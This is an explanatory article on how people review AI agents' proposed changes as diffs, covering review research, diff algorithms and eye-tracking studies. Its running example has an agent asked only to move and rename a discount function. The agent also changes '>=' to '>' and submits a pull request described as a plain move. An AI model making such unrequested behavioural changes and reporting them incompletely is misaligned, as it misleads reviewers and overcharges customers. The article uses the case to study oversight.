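# Reviewing AI agents' proposed changes as diffs: code, documents and data

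## What a diff shows and what a reviewer is asked to decide

A diff shows the differences between two versions of a file or set of files. Programmers have long used diffs to check one another's work, and they now also use them to check the work of agents, which are AI systems that edit files or take other actions over several steps to complete a task a person has set. An agent may rewrite part of a program, a spreadsheet or a contract. A person then looks at a diff, or a summary of one, and decides whether to keep the changes.

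Reading diffs alone at a screen is a fairly recent way to review code. In *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) trace it back to the formal inspections that Fagan introduced in 1976, in which a small team with fixed roles and written checklists met to go through a program. In the 1990s Votta found that inspectors noticed most defects while preparing alone, which weakened the case for meeting. By then, open-source projects were already working without meetings. A contributor posted a patch, a text file listing the proposed changes, to a mailing list, where anyone could read it and reply. GitHub, which launched in 2008, popularized the pull request (PR), a set of changes submitted for review before it is merged into the main version.

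### Hunks and views

A diff tool leaves out most of what stayed the same. It prints hunks, each of them one contiguous block of changed lines with a few unchanged lines around it so that the reader can find the place. This hunk comes from an imaginary settings file:

```diff
@@ -11,3 +11,3 @@
 currency = "EUR"
-max_items = 20
+max_items = 25
 timeout = 30
```

The top line shows that three lines starting at line 11 in the old version correspond to three lines starting at line 11 in the new one. A minus sign marks a line that exists only in the old version, and a plus sign marks a line that exists only in the new one. Programmers call this layout a unified view because both versions share one column. A side-by-side view puts the old version on the left and the new one on the right, with matching lines aligned.

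Either layout needs an earlier version to compare with. If the file is new, every line is an addition and the diff is the whole file. New files are common in some kinds of work. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, collected 2,870 pull requests that touched instruction files, the text files that tell agents how to behave in a project. Of the 5,475 instruction-file changes in those pull requests, 72.4% added a new file, so the reviewer had to judge the text without an earlier version.

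### One edit, from instruction to approval

Suppose a shop takes 10% off any order of at least 100. The rule sits in a file called pricing.py:

```python
def discount(total):
    if total >= 100:
        return 0.10
    return 0.0
```

The shop's developer asks an agent to move this function into a file of its own and give it a clearer name. The request is for a refactoring, a change to the structure of code that should leave its behaviour the same. The agent deletes the function from pricing.py and writes this in a new file, discounts.py:

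```python
def discount_rate(total):
    if total > 100:
        return 0.10
    return 0.0
```

The developer wanted the move, and the new name is better because the function returns a rate. But the agent also changed "total is at least 100" to "total is more than 100". This is a behavioural change, meaning that it alters what the program does for at least one input. An order of exactly 100 used to cost 90 and now costs 100, while all other orders cost the same as before.

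The agent works mostly unobserved between the instruction and the new file. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) describes how coding agents run in a temporary environment, where they execute code, read the error messages and adjust before they submit a pull request. In the shop's case, the agent would also update any code that called the old name and run the tests. If no test uses an order of exactly 100, they all pass. The agent then opens a pull request with a short description, perhaps "Move discount logic to its own module".

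An agent's proposed change then goes through the same routine as a person's. Davila and Nunes (2021), in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review*, break it into steps. The author packages the changed code with a description. Someone selects reviewers, and the tool notifies them. Each reviewer compares the change with the previous version, writes comments and discusses them with the author. The reviewers then accept the change, reject it or ask for rework, which starts another round.

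The person who decides whether to accept an agent's change is very often the person who assigned the task. In Cynthia and colleagues' data, which ran to August 2025, the same developer assigned the task and merged the result in 6,337 of 6,819 accepted agent pull requests. Someone else may have read the change in some of those cases.

People usually review an agent's changes in a pull request, in an editor, or in a document with marked edits. In an editor, the agent's edits appear in the open file, and the person who asked for them accepts or rejects them, often within seconds and before any colleague has seen them. In a document such as a contract or report, a word processor displays the agent's insertions and deletions, and a reader accepts or rejects each one. Most research concerns pull requests, partly because public projects keep their diffs, comments and approvals where anyone can collect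 them, whereas a click in an editor usually leaves no public record.

At all three points, the reviewer must answer yes or no. To do so, they have to judge whether the agent did what the task required and nothing else, whether the code works, and whether the next person will understand it. The diff contains only some of the information needed. For example, the text of discounts.py doesn't show whether ">" is a mistake or a change the shop's owner requested last week. How the diff tool compares files also determines whether the reviewer sees the old and new conditions next to each other.

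Reviewers find this missing background harder to deal with than the code itself. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, outcomes, and challenges of modern code review*, observed, interviewed and surveyed developers at Microsoft and found that understanding the change and the reason for it was clearly the main difficulty. Of the 873 programmers who answered their survey, 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review. One explained that judging even a small change in unfamiliar code often means reading far more code than the change contains.

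### What review is for

In Bacchelli and Bird's survey of programmers, 44% ranked finding defects as the main purpose of review, and 39% put code improvement first, meaning readability, consistency and the removal of unused code. Smaller groups gave priority to finding a better solution, passing on knowledge or keeping the team aware of what was changing. Outsiders can easily overlook these last aims. A reviewer who reads the discount change learns that the rule is now in discounts.py, which is useful even if she finds nothing wrong. Programmers who write scientific software have similar expectations. In *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025), 62.3% of respondents strongly agreed that review makes code easier to maintain and another 29.5% somewhat agreed, though several added that it depends on what the reviewer looks for.

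Reviewers' comments match the second aim better than the first. Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 comments from Microsoft's review tool by hand and found that 29% were about code improvements and 14% about defects. Of the 78 comments on defects, 65 concerned logic, typically something small like a wrong condition or a forgotten corner case, and only six concerned high-level problems. The discount defect is similarly small. The sample came from threads with at least two comments, so it excluded remarks that the author fixed without replying.

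Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014), in *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, looked at the code instead of the comments. They wanted projects that reviewed every change. More than 30 candidates claimed to, but only two did: ConQAT, a toolkit for monitoring software quality, and GROMACS, a program for simulating molecules. For each task, they compared the version submitted for review with the versions that followed, and classified over 1,400 changes. They labelled a change functional if it altered what the software does and maintainability-related if it did not. Where both labels fitted, they chose functional.

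Even with that rule, about three quarters of the changes concerned maintainability (69% in GROMACS, and 75% and 81% in two samples from ConQAT). Edits to code comments were the largest category. Under this scheme, a reviewer who gets "discount_rate" renamed again prompts a maintainability change, and one who gets ">=" restored prompts a functional change.

The 75:25 split describes the changes made during review. It doesn't measure how well reviewers catch defects, because nobody knows how many functional defects the code contained. Authors who test their work before submitting it leave fewer defects to find. The split also counts a restored discount and a corrected typo equally. Still, the interviews at Microsoft suggest that the difficulty of finding defects partly explains the split. Developers there complained of colleagues who commented on formatting because it was easy, and one had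 seen reviewers do this while missing security problems. Survey respondents also rated finding defects as the aim that requires the most understanding of the change.

The evidence is less clear for agents' pull requests. Cynthia and colleagues coded 340 human comments on accepted ones and found that 53–59% concerned maintainability and 18–25% concerned function, depending on how central the commenter was to the project. These shares are close to the older pattern. In *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, Haider and Zimmermann (2026) report that 38.5% of 19,007 comments fell under functional correctness, logic and features, but this category also includes suggestions about approach and new features, which other schemes count elsewhere. A language model assigned the labels and agreed with a human annotator on 79% of 571 test comments. The difference between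 the two results is probably due more to how the studies categorized comments than to what reviewers do.

### How studies measure a review

The most direct way to find out what reviewers catch is to plant defects. A researcher gives the discount change to 40 people, say, and counts how many report the altered condition. If 12 do, the detection rate is 30%. With other common measures, the researcher doesn't know how many chances reviewers had to catch a defect. But planted-defect studies are artificial. Participants usually review code they have never worked on, the researcher picks the defects, and people who know they are being watched may try harder than usual. Beller and colleagues avoided that last problem by studying reviews that had already taken place, but they could not know what the reviewers had missed.

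Review time is easy to record but hard to interpret. The interval between opening and merging a pull request includes nights, meetings and waiting for someone to notice it. Time spent with the diff on screen is a better measure, but a long review can mean care or confusion, and a quick one may come from a reviewer who already knows the file thoroughly. Researchers can learn more with an eye tracker, which records where a reviewer looks and for how long. If she never looked at the second line of "discount_rate", she can hardly have checked it. But looking at a line doesn't prove that she checked it. She may look straight at ">" and find nothing odd because she doesn't remember that the old line had ">=".

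Later bug fixes are the measure of review closest to what a project cares about. Researchers trace a fix back to the change that introduced the bug, then check whether and how anyone reviewed it. *A Roadmap for Modern Code Review*, by Yang, Gao and colleagues, cites a finding that unreviewed commits (saved sets of changes) are twice as likely to introduce defects as reviewed ones. But nobody assigned those commits to review at random, so people who skip review may differ in other ways from those who don't. The method also misses every bug that nobody reports, and a customer who pays 100 instead of 90 may never notice.

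Studies of real projects rely mostly on review comments, which are plentiful and free to collect but don't reliably show what changed during review. In GROMACS, author and reviewer dropped 35% of reviewers' suggestions. Across the samples of Beller and colleagues, between 10% and 22% of the changes made during review answered no written comment, and in ConQAT almost all of these were the author's own idea. Comments also miss any discussion that happens out loud. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a comparison by Khelifi and colleagues in which the median pull request had no inline comments, whether it came from an agent or a person.

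A comment also doesn't prove that its writer caught a defect. A reviewer of the discount change could ask "Why a separate file?" without noticing that a customer with an order of 100 loses the discount. Yang, He and Zhou checked each substantive comment, meaning one that raises an actual concern about the change, by looking at whether the author later altered the text in question, how people replied, and whether the claim was true. They discarded only 25 of 1,987 as false. So the concerns reviewers wrote down were mostly sound, at least for instruction files, but this check doesn't cover problems that nobody raised.

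An approval proves even less, because a reviewer can approve without comment after comparing the two functions character by character or without opening discounts.py, and the record is identical. In the same study, rubber-stamp approvals accounted for 18.9% of human reviews. That figure is based on what reviewers wrote, so some of them may have read the file closely and had nothing to add. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) similarly notes that whether an agent's pull request was merged is not enough to understand how people reviewed it. If the shop's developer approves and merges the discount change, the project's history will show a reviewed refactoring with passing tests, even though the new code calculates a wrong price.

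## How differences are computed, by line, by syntax and by meaning

A diff tool receives two versions of a text but no record of the edits between them. It has to work out which parts of the old version correspond to which parts of the new one, and usually more than one matching is possible.

### Comparing lines

Most review tools compare files line by line. GitHub's pull requests, the review system Gerrit and Meta's in-house tool all use an algorithm that Eugene Myers published in 1986, according to Alikhanifard and Tsantalis (2024), who have built an alternative. A line-based diff treats each line as indivisible, so if someone changes one character, the tool reports the old line as deleted and a new line as added.

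A line-based diff tool usually tries to keep as many lines as possible. It finds a longest common subsequence of the two files, which is the longest list of lines that occur in both in the same order, though not necessarily next to each other. It keeps those lines and marks the rest of the old file as deleted and the rest of the new file as added. If the old file has N lines, the new one M, and the longest common subsequence L, there are N − L deletions and M − L additions. The shortest possible list of edits, called an edit script, therefore has N + M − 2L steps.

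Suppose each letter stands for a line, the old file is ABCABBA and the new one is CBABAC. Their longest common subsequences have four lines, for example CABA. The shortest edit script keeps four such lines, deletes the other three of the old file's seven lines and adds the other two of the new file's six, for a total of five steps.

Myers's algorithm finds such a script without listing every subsequence. It searches for a route from the top left to the bottom right of a grid, with the old lines along the top and the new lines down the side. A step to the right deletes an old line, and a step down adds a new one. Where an old line equals a new line, a diagonal step keeps it and does not count as an edit. The algorithm works out how far it can get with no edits, then with one, then with two, taking every diagonal step it can. For each number of edits, it stores only the furthest point reached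 on each diagonal of the grid. It stops when a route reaches the bottom right, and no shorter script can exist because it has already tried every smaller number of edits. Starting with the fewest edits also makes it quick when a large file has changed only a little.

The table follows the winning route for the two files of letters.

| Edits so far | Latest edit | Lines then kept for free | Old lines used | New lines used |
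|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | delete A | none | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | delete B | C | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | add B | A, B | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | delete B | A | 7 | 5 |
| 5 | add C | none | 7 | 6 |

As a diff, the route looks like this:

```diff
-A
-B
 C
+B
 A
 B
-B
 A
+C
```

But BABA is also a common subsequence of four lines, and keeping it gives a different diff of the same length:

```diff
-A
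+C
 B
-C
 A
 B
-B
 A
+C
```

Both diffs are correct. Which one the tool prints depends on details such as whether it tries deletions before additions.

### When the shortest diff misleads

Counting edits gives every kept line the same value, so a closing bracket counts as much as the first line of a function. *Toward Interactive Optimization of Source Code Differences* (Yagi and Hayashi, 2024) gives an example from a Java file. A programmer had deleted two methods (functions that belong to a class) and added comments to the two that remained. The deleted methods also had comments, and Java comments of this kind all open with the same line. Myers's algorithm paired the old comments with the new ones because that kept more lines, so the diff showed the unchanged method "getCount" as deleted and added again.

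Git, the version-control system behind GitHub, offers an alternative called histogram, which Nugroho, Hata and Matsumoto (2019) describe in *How Different Are Different diff Algorithms in Git?* Histogram counts how often each line occurs and looks for a rare line that both versions contain, such as the opening line of a function. It pairs the two occurrences, splits both files at that point, and repeats the procedure on the parts above and below. A line that occurs many times in the whole file may occur only once in one of these parts, so histogram can use it there. Because histogram pairs rare lines first, common lines such as lone brackets have less influence on the overall pairing.

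Two of the study's researchers compared Myers and histogram diffs for 377 files, sampled from 21,590 where the two algorithms had placed changes differently. For changes to code, they preferred histogram in 62.6% of cases and Myers in 16.9%, and rated the rest equal. For comments and other text, they found the two almost equally good. In one example, a programmer had moved a check into a separate method. Histogram's diff was easier to follow, even though it listed 13 changed lines and Myers listed 11, because Myers showed two untouched statements as deleted and added again.

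The preference for histogram is fairly convincing on readability, but it comes from two people who did not review the code for defects. The choice of algorithm also matters less often than the percentages might suggest, because the two algorithms placed changes differently in only 1.4% to 7.6% of files across the 14 Java projects in one part of the study.

Histogram can't produce the readable version of the Java comment example, so Yagi and Hayashi propose letting a person correct the diff. The user clicks on a line that the tool has wrongly paired, or wrongly shown as deleted or added. The tool then removes the corresponding steps from the grid and finds the shortest remaining route, so the user doesn't have to specify the right pairing. An author could do this once before submitting a change so that reviewers don't have to.

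In a simulation on 9,185 changes, the best possible single click produced the target diff in 59% of cases, and three clicks or fewer were enough in 92%. The target was the histogram diff and no people took part, so it is still unknown whether people would choose the right lines or find the result easier to review.

### Comparing syntax trees

None of this helps with the discount change. Both algorithms compare a file with its own earlier version, and the function has moved to a different file:

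```diff
pricing.py
-def discount(total):
-    if total >= 100:
-        return 0.10
-    return 0.0

discounts.py
+def discount_rate(total):
+    if total > 100:
+        return 0.10
+    return 0.0
```

The reviewer sees four deletions in one file and four additions in another. The diff shows the altered comparison the same way as the lines that only moved. If other files in the pull request come between the two, she may have to remember the old condition while she scrolls.

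A syntax-aware diff compares the structure of the programs instead of their lines. GumTree, which Falleri and colleagues introduced in 2014, is probably the best-known tool of this kind. It begins by parsing each version, which means turning the text into a tree whose branches follow the grammar of the language. A simplified tree for the old function looks like this:

```text
function "discount"
    parameters
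        total
    body
        if
            comparison ">="
                total
                100
            block
                return
                    0.10
        return
            0.0
```

Each entry is a node, and the nodes nested below it are its descendants. The tree for the new function has the same shape and differs only in two labels, the function's name and the comparison operator.

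GumTree next looks for identical subtrees, starting with the largest. It skips single names and numbers at this stage because they recur throughout a program and would match by chance. Here it pairs the parameter list, the block that returns 0.10 and the final return statement. It can't pair the comparisons yet because their operators differ.

It then works upwards and pairs containers, such as function bodies, that share enough matched descendants. The measure is the Dice coefficient:

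*similarity(a, b) = 2 × matched pairs inside a and b ÷ (descendants of a + descendants of b)*

The score runs from 0, when the two containers share nothing, to 1, when every descendant has a match in the other container. Each body in the example has nine descendants. The previous step matched five of them (the block, its return statement and 0.10, plus the final return statement and 0.0), so the score is 2 × 5 ÷ (9 + 9), or about 0.56. If the score passes a set threshold, GumTree pairs the bodies and looks for further pairs among the nodes left inside them, where it can match the two comparisons.

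The edit script follows from the pairs. An unmatched node is a deletion or an addition. A pair with different labels is an update, and a pair now under a different parent is a move. If the agent had edited the function in place, the script would contain two updates, one to the name and one to the operator. A line-based diff of the same edit would show two lines deleted and two added.

However, standard GumTree also compares only one pair of files at a time, so with the function in discounts.py, it would report one function deleted and another added, much like the line-based diff.

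### Wrong matches and what RefactoringMiner adds

Like Myers's algorithm, GumTree favours short edit scripts, on the theory that they are easier to understand. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis collected real changes where this preference leads to an incorrect diff. In Buck, a tool for building software, a programmer had moved nearly all the code of the method "getAllPaths" into a new method, "getAllPathsWork", and made the old method call the new one. GumTree paired the old "getAllPaths" with "getAllPathsWork" because they had the most code in common, so a reviewer would think someone had renamed the method. The correct diff has a longer edit script because it lists all the code that moved.

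Other errors occur because GumTree can match each node with only one other node. When a programmer replaces two copies of some code with a single shared method, GumTree can match only one of the copies with that method. In one case, it matched the other copy with unrelated new code. In another, a programmer had moved methods to other files, and GumTree matched them with methods new to the original file, so the moves again looked like renaming. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis cite a comparison by Fan and colleagues in which GumTree produced inaccurate pairs in 20% to 29% of file revisions.

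RefactoringMiner 3.0 compares all the files in a change together and uses knowledge of the Java language to guide the matching. It first matches classes, methods and fields whose signatures are unchanged (a method's signature is its name and the types of its parameters). Within each matched class, it compares the remaining methods statement by statement to find any with a new name or new parameters. It then looks for renamed or moved classes. Last, it compares the leftover methods across all classes to detect any that moved to another file.

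RefactoringMiner decides whether two statements correspond by checking whether substituting names, values and other elements makes them identical, rather than by using a similarity score. If a call to a new method replaces code in an existing method, the tool looks for the missing code in the new one. It can also match a node with several others, so it can pair both copies of duplicated code with the method that replaced them.

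The discount example is in Python, which this version doesn't handle. For a Java equivalent, an accurate syntax-aware diff would list three things:

- The function moved from the pricing file to the discounts file.
- Its name changed from "discount" to "discount_rate".
- The comparison changed from ">=" to ">".

The developer asked for the move and the rename but not the operator change, so that change stands out. Programmers often mix changes this way. Negara and colleagues, cited by Alikhanifard and Tsantalis, found that 46% of refactored program elements were edited or refactored further in the same commit. A tool that hides refactorings from reviewers (discussed in a later section) therefore has to leave the other edits visible.

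To test the tool, Alikhanifard and Tsantalis built an answer key of correct pairs for 800 bug-fixing commits and 188 refactoring commits. They ran six syntax-aware diff tools on each commit, inspected the results and combined the correct parts, adding by hand any pairs that all the tools had missed. One author usually inspected the results. The two discussed the doubtful cases, about 3% of the total, and members of their research group voted on the few that remained doubtful. The work took six person-months.

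On bug fixes, every tool found at least 98% of the correct pairs of statements, but the tools differed much more on refactorings. In the table, precision is the share of a tool's pairs that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct pairs that the tool found. "Greedy" and "simple" are two versions of GumTree's matching procedure.

| Tool, on 188 refactoring commits | Precision for statements | Recall for statements | Perfect diffs, statements only | Perfect diffs, including parts of statements |
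|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefactoringMiner 3.0 | 99.7% | 99.5% | 82.4% | 70.2% |
| GumTree 3.0, greedy | 91.5% | 74.1% | 14.9% | 4.8% |
| GumTree 3.0, simple | 91.7% | 73.9% | 13.8% | 8.5% |

The last column matters most for the discount change, because an operator is only part of a statement. Moves between files also matter. For these, RefactoringMiner found 99.6% of the correct pairs and no false ones. A version of GumTree that Alikhanifard and Tsantalis extended to search across files found about 97%, but about one in ten of its pairs was wrong.

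These figures probably make RefactoringMiner look somewhat better than it is. Its developers also wrote the correct answers used for scoring, with criteria such as the programmer's apparent intent and the visual appeal of the diff. They included only refactoring commits that changed one or two files, while an agent's pull request may change dozens. But RefactoringMiner's advantage on refactorings is likely real, at least for Java, because GumTree's errors in the published examples are obvious and the gap in recall is too large for a few disputed pairs to explain.

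### The case for comparing text

A syntax-aware tool needs a parser for every language it handles, and someone has to update each parser when the language changes. A text-based tool works on any text file, including one that contains a syntax error. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *BDiff* that most developers still use text-based tools for these reasons. When they ran GumTree, a syntax-aware tool, on 2,977 changes to Python, Java and XML files, it failed on 69 of the XML files. In another 128 cases it reported no difference because it ignores formatting changes.

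BDiff tries to recover some of the advantages of syntax without a parser. It takes the deleted and added lines from Git and looks for split, merged or partly edited lines, and for moved or copied blocks of lines. The possible matches often overlap, so an optimization algorithm selects a consistent set that keeps the edit script short. But BDiff looks for moved blocks only within a single file. For the discount change, it would show the same four deletions and four additions as Git.

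Lu and colleagues asked five software engineers and five graduate students to score the output of six tools on 300 changes, with 6 as the best score. BDiff averaged 5.73. An older text-based tool called ldiff, which can detect edited and moved lines, came second with 5.04, and Git's ordinary diff scored 4.61. GumTree scored only 4.09, and three of the five engineers said its output was hard to understand. Raters also complained that in complicated changes, BDiff sometimes marked so many moves and copies that Git's plain additions and deletions were easier to read.

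GumTree's low score conflicts with an earlier study, in which raters mostly found its output easier to understand than a standard text diff. Lu and colleagues point out that those raters all came from research teams and that the changes were smaller. The display may also have lowered GumTree's score. The researchers showed every other tool's results in BDiff's style, while GumTree kept its own interface, and one engineer complained that it didn't line up the two versions properly. Tools that failed on a change also received the lowest score automatically. The ratings are better evidence of which complete product people liked than of whether text or syntax is the better basis for a diff.

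Two of the six tools were language models, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-32B, prompted to write the edit script directly. Both missed edits and gave wrong line numbers, and they scored 4.13 and 1.53. They took an average of 38 and 67 seconds per change, while BDiff took less than a tenth of a second. Neither language model was among the strongest available in 2025, so stronger models may make fewer errors.

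To test BDiff, researchers made random edits to 3,000 files. BDiff correctly identified 95.3% of the edits, but only about 83% of the moved and copied blocks. The test included only the kinds of edit that BDiff can recognize, and real programmers also make other kinds.

None of these evaluations measured whether reviewers found more defects. Nugroho and colleagues and Lu and colleagues asked which diffs people preferred, Alikhanifard and Tsantalis checked the pairs against an answer key, and Yagi and Hayashi counted simulated clicks. The closest evidence comes from experiments with professional developers, which Alikhanifard and Tsantalis cite as showing that syntax-aware diffs help people understand complex changes. More reviewers would probably catch the altered operator if the tool listed it separately. A study could measure the effect by planting defects and comparing how many reviewers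 find with each kind of diff.

### Whether two versions behave alike

Even a perfect syntax-aware diff shows only what changed in a program's text and structure. The developer who asked for a refactoring wants to know whether the program still does the same thing, which structure doesn't reliably show. Rewriting "total >= 100" as "100 <= total" changes the syntax tree but not the discount. Moving a function can change what it does even if its text stays the same. If the function used a limit defined in pricing.py, and discounts.py defined a different limit under the same name, moving the function from pricing.py to discounts.py would change some customers' prices.

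It would be convenient to have a tool that takes any two programs and always answers correctly whether they behave alike. No such tool can exist. Consider these two functions:

```python
def old(total):
    return 0.10

def new(total):
    task()
    return 0.10
```

Here "task" stands for any program that takes no input and affects nothing outside itself. If the task eventually stops, both functions return 0.10 for every order, so they behave alike. If it runs forever, the new function never returns. A tool that could always determine whether the two functions behave alike could therefore also determine whether any such task eventually stops.

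Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide in every case whether a program will eventually stop. If one could, a programmer could write a task that uses it to predict whether the task itself will stop, and then does the opposite, looping forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping at once if it is "runs forever". The prediction is wrong either way, so the supposed program can't exist. Neither can a tool that always determines whether two programs behave the same, because it could be used to decide whether a program stops.

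The proof rules out a tool that answers correctly for every program, but a tool can still answer correctly for many programs if it may sometimes return "unknown". The discount functions are easy because they contain no loops and differ in a single comparison. A program that solves inequalities can find the one total for which their results differ without running either function. Longer programs with loops, databases or calls to other services are much harder to analyse this way. Developers more often run both versions on selected inputs and compare the results, which the section on test results covers.

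## How people read a diff, and what happens as it grows

A diff can show a changed condition, but the reviewer still has to look at it, remember the old condition and realize that the difference matters. Researchers have used eye trackers to study where reviewers look and memory tests to study how much they can keep in mind. They have also studied whether reviewers miss more in large changes than in small ones. This question is more pressing with agents, because they can write large changes quickly and pull requests have grown as programmers use more AI (a later section gives the figures).

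### What an eye tracker records

When people read, their eyes make brief stops, called fixations, and jumps between them, called saccades. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) counts a stop as a fixation if it lasts more than 200 milliseconds. Readers take in information mainly during fixations. Researchers also mark areas of interest, which are regions of the screen to analyse separately, such as a function or a single line. They can then add up the fixation time in each area, measure the length of the saccades and trace the order in which a person visited the areas.

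For the discount change, a researcher might mark the deleted line containing "total >= 100" in pricing.py and the added line containing "total > 100" in discounts.py. If the reviewer's eyes go back and forth between them, she is probably comparing the two conditions. If she looks at each line once, several minutes apart, she may be reading the new function without comparing it to the old one.

A long fixation can mean that the reader is interested, careful or stuck. Researchers usually take short saccades as a sign of detailed reading and long ones as a sign of scanning or skipping. But *From Tokens to Structure* (2026) cites an experiment in which background styling in a code editor changed where novices looked but did not significantly change how well they understood the code.

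### How programmers' eyes move through code

Programmers skip around when they read code rather than reading it straight through. *Do Developers Read Type Information?* (2026) describes a study by Rodeghero and McMillan, who recorded programmers reading code in order to summarize it. The programmers mostly read from left to right, but with a lot of skimming and disorderly scanning. Novices tend to follow the order of the text, while experts jump to the code that would run next or to a place that could confirm a guess.

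*Does Order Matter?* (2026) summarizes two earlier eye-tracking studies that largely agree on which parts of a program developers look at most. In one, developers looked mostly at function calls, then at control flow (the conditions and loops that determine what runs) and at the lines that declare methods. In the other, method signatures drew the most attention. The altered line in "discount_rate" is a condition, so a reviewer would probably look at it. A wrong number in a long settings file may get less attention.

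The first minutes of a review also seem to matter. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2006 study in which Uwano and colleagues tracked the eyes of people looking for defects in source code. Uwano's team identified a pattern they called a scan, in which the reviewer reads all the code once before studying individual lines. Participants who spent too little time on the scan took longer to find the defects. Sharif, Falcone and Maletic repeated the experiment in 2012 and found that reviewers who scanned for longer found the defect sooner.

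A first pass plausibly helps because the reviewer learns the code's overall purpose and can then ignore lines that don't matter. However, participants decided for themselves whether to scan, so those who did may simply have been more skilled reviewers. They also had all the code, whereas a diff shows only hunks, so someone who scans a diff learns what changed before learning what the program does.

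Looking longer at a faulty line is also correlated with finding more faults, according to a study by Chandrika and colleagues that Khojah and colleagues cite. This doesn't show that looking longer helps people find faults, because someone who has just noticed a bug will naturally keep looking at it.

### When reviewers think a machine wrote the code

In 2020, Bertram and colleagues tested whether reviewers read a patch differently if they believe a machine wrote it. Automatic repair tools had produced every patch, but the researchers presented some as human work (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*). When reviewers thought a patch came from a machine, they looked less at the code and more at the tests. The average length of their saccades, the quick eye movements between fixations, hardly changed.

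Turning to the tests is reasonable if they are good. In the discount change, it would mislead the reviewer, because the tests pass but none of them uses an order of exactly 100. Bertram's experiment also predates coding agents. The repair tools of that time made small fixes to known bugs, so the results may not apply to reviewing a feature that an agent wrote from a short request.

Other labels shift attention too. In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) gave 37 students six patches for a Java charting library. They varied each patch's priority and described its author as either a senior developer at $100 an hour or a developer at $40. Students spent more visual effort on high-priority patches and rated them as better, although the researchers had controlled for quality. The author's stated seniority changed where students looked. Neither label significantly changed whether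 they accepted the patch. The manuscript also contains passages that seem to describe a different experiment, so its details are less reliable.

Tang and colleagues asked 28 people from a university, mostly students, to check and repair Java code written by Copilot, GitHub's language-model assistant. The researchers had chosen prompts that led Copilot to make mistakes, such as setting the colour of a lion's feathers in a program for managing a zoo. They told half the participants that Copilot had written the code. Those participants repaired the code more successfully, searched for more information and used Copilot more often than the others, but also reported a higher mental workload. The participants who had not been told often failed to recognize that the code came from a language model.

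This suggests that knowing where code came from can help people find its faults. But each group had only 14 people, and they were repairing the code themselves, which gives more chances to find an error than reading a diff does. The study also used the Copilot of its time, and current agents are less likely to make a mistake like giving a lion feathers.

Khojah and colleagues (2026) tested professionals and kept the code constant. Their 32 participants worked for 20 organizations in two European countries and had an average of seven years' experience. Each had up to ten minutes to review each of four Python files of about 77 lines. The researchers took the code from two popular open-source projects, using versions from before October 2021 to be certain that people had written it. They then simplified the files and planted faults.

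The researchers then picked seven pieces of code, each 2 to 25 lines long, as areas of interest. Some participants saw a piece labeled as the work of "CodeForgeAI", an invented tool, while others saw the same piece without a label. Each participant reviewed two files with labels and two without, in an order that varied between participants. Comparing the same lines with and without a label separates the effect of the reviewer's belief about the code from the effect of its quality.

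Participants fixated on labelled code for longer. The statistical model estimated the effect at 0.33 on a natural-log scale (95% credible interval 0.09 to 0.56), or roughly 39% more fixation time (9% to 75%). This estimate doesn't include differences in the effect between pieces of code, which were large. The label made almost no difference for pieces that people could read quickly. It added about 5 seconds to an average of 15 for six lines with nested conditions, and about 15 seconds, an increase of 60%, for the most demanding piece, which was 25 lines long.

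Saccade length was about 85 to 110 pixels both with and without the label. Khojah and colleagues treat short saccades as a sign of thoroughness, so they conclude that reviewers spent more time on labelled code but did not review it more thoroughly. Several participants had said in interviews that they reviewed labelled code more thoroughly.

The evidence for the extra time is convincing, but the data don't establish that the reading was "no more thorough". A reviewer who reads a line twice makes jumps of about the same length as one who reads it once, and most people would call the second reading more thorough. The label could also account for some of the extra time, because it came with coloured highlighting and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen participants said they used the prompt. Some went back and forth between the prompt and the code to check that they matched,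 while others read the prompt first as an explanation. An experiment with a plain label and no prompt would better show how much the belief alone matters.

Participants in the interviews also interpreted the same label differently. Twenty said it did not change how they judged the code, while the other twelve adjusted their criteria to what they expected of AI. Those who trusted AI expected the logic to be right and looked for poor style and inconsistency, while those who distrusted it checked the logic. A team that only tells its reviewers to be careful with AI-written code may therefore get quite different reviews.

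Khojah and colleagues planted faults to make the reviews realistic but did not count how many the participants found. Their results therefore describe attention and don't show whether the extra seconds helped participants find more faults. Each file was also presented as entirely new, so none of the 32 participants had to compare a deleted line with an added one, which is the only way to see the discount defect.

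### What a reviewer has to remember

Working memory holds information for a short time while a person uses it. For example, it lets a reader remember what a pronoun refers to. It has room for only a few items, though people can combine several into one. An experienced programmer may remember a familiar loop as a single item, while a beginner has to remember its parts.

Review is especially demanding on working memory when a defect is delocalised, meaning that a reviewer can see it only by relating separate pieces of code. The altered discount condition is delocalised because it looks wrong only when compared with the old one, unlike a misspelt error message, which is a local defect because the line is wrong by itself.

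In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (2019), Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli tested whether people with better working memory find more of these defects. Fifty people, 46 of them professionals, completed three reviews of changes to jEdit, a text editor for programmers. The review page showed the old and new versions side by side. The changes contained 22 defects in total, six of them delocalised. The researchers had planted nearly all 22. Afterwards, 45 participants took a memory test in which they memorised a series of letters, doing a sum after each one.

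The researchers used Kendall's rank correlation to compare reviewers' memory scores with the number of defects they found. It is based on whether, in each pair of reviewers, the one with the better memory score also found more defects. The correlation is 1 if this is true of every pair, −1 if the opposite is true of every pair, and about 0 if there is no connection. It was 0.24 for delocalised defects and −0.01 for all other defects. If there were no ties, 0.24 would mean that the reviewer with the better score found more delocalised defects in 62% of pairs and fewer in 38%.

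Memory therefore seems to help specifically with the kind of defect that requires it, but only moderately. Some people with high memory scores found few delocalised defects. Reviewing time was a stronger predictor, with each additional 15 minutes associated with about one more defect found. This too is only a correlation, and people who find more defects also need time to write them down.

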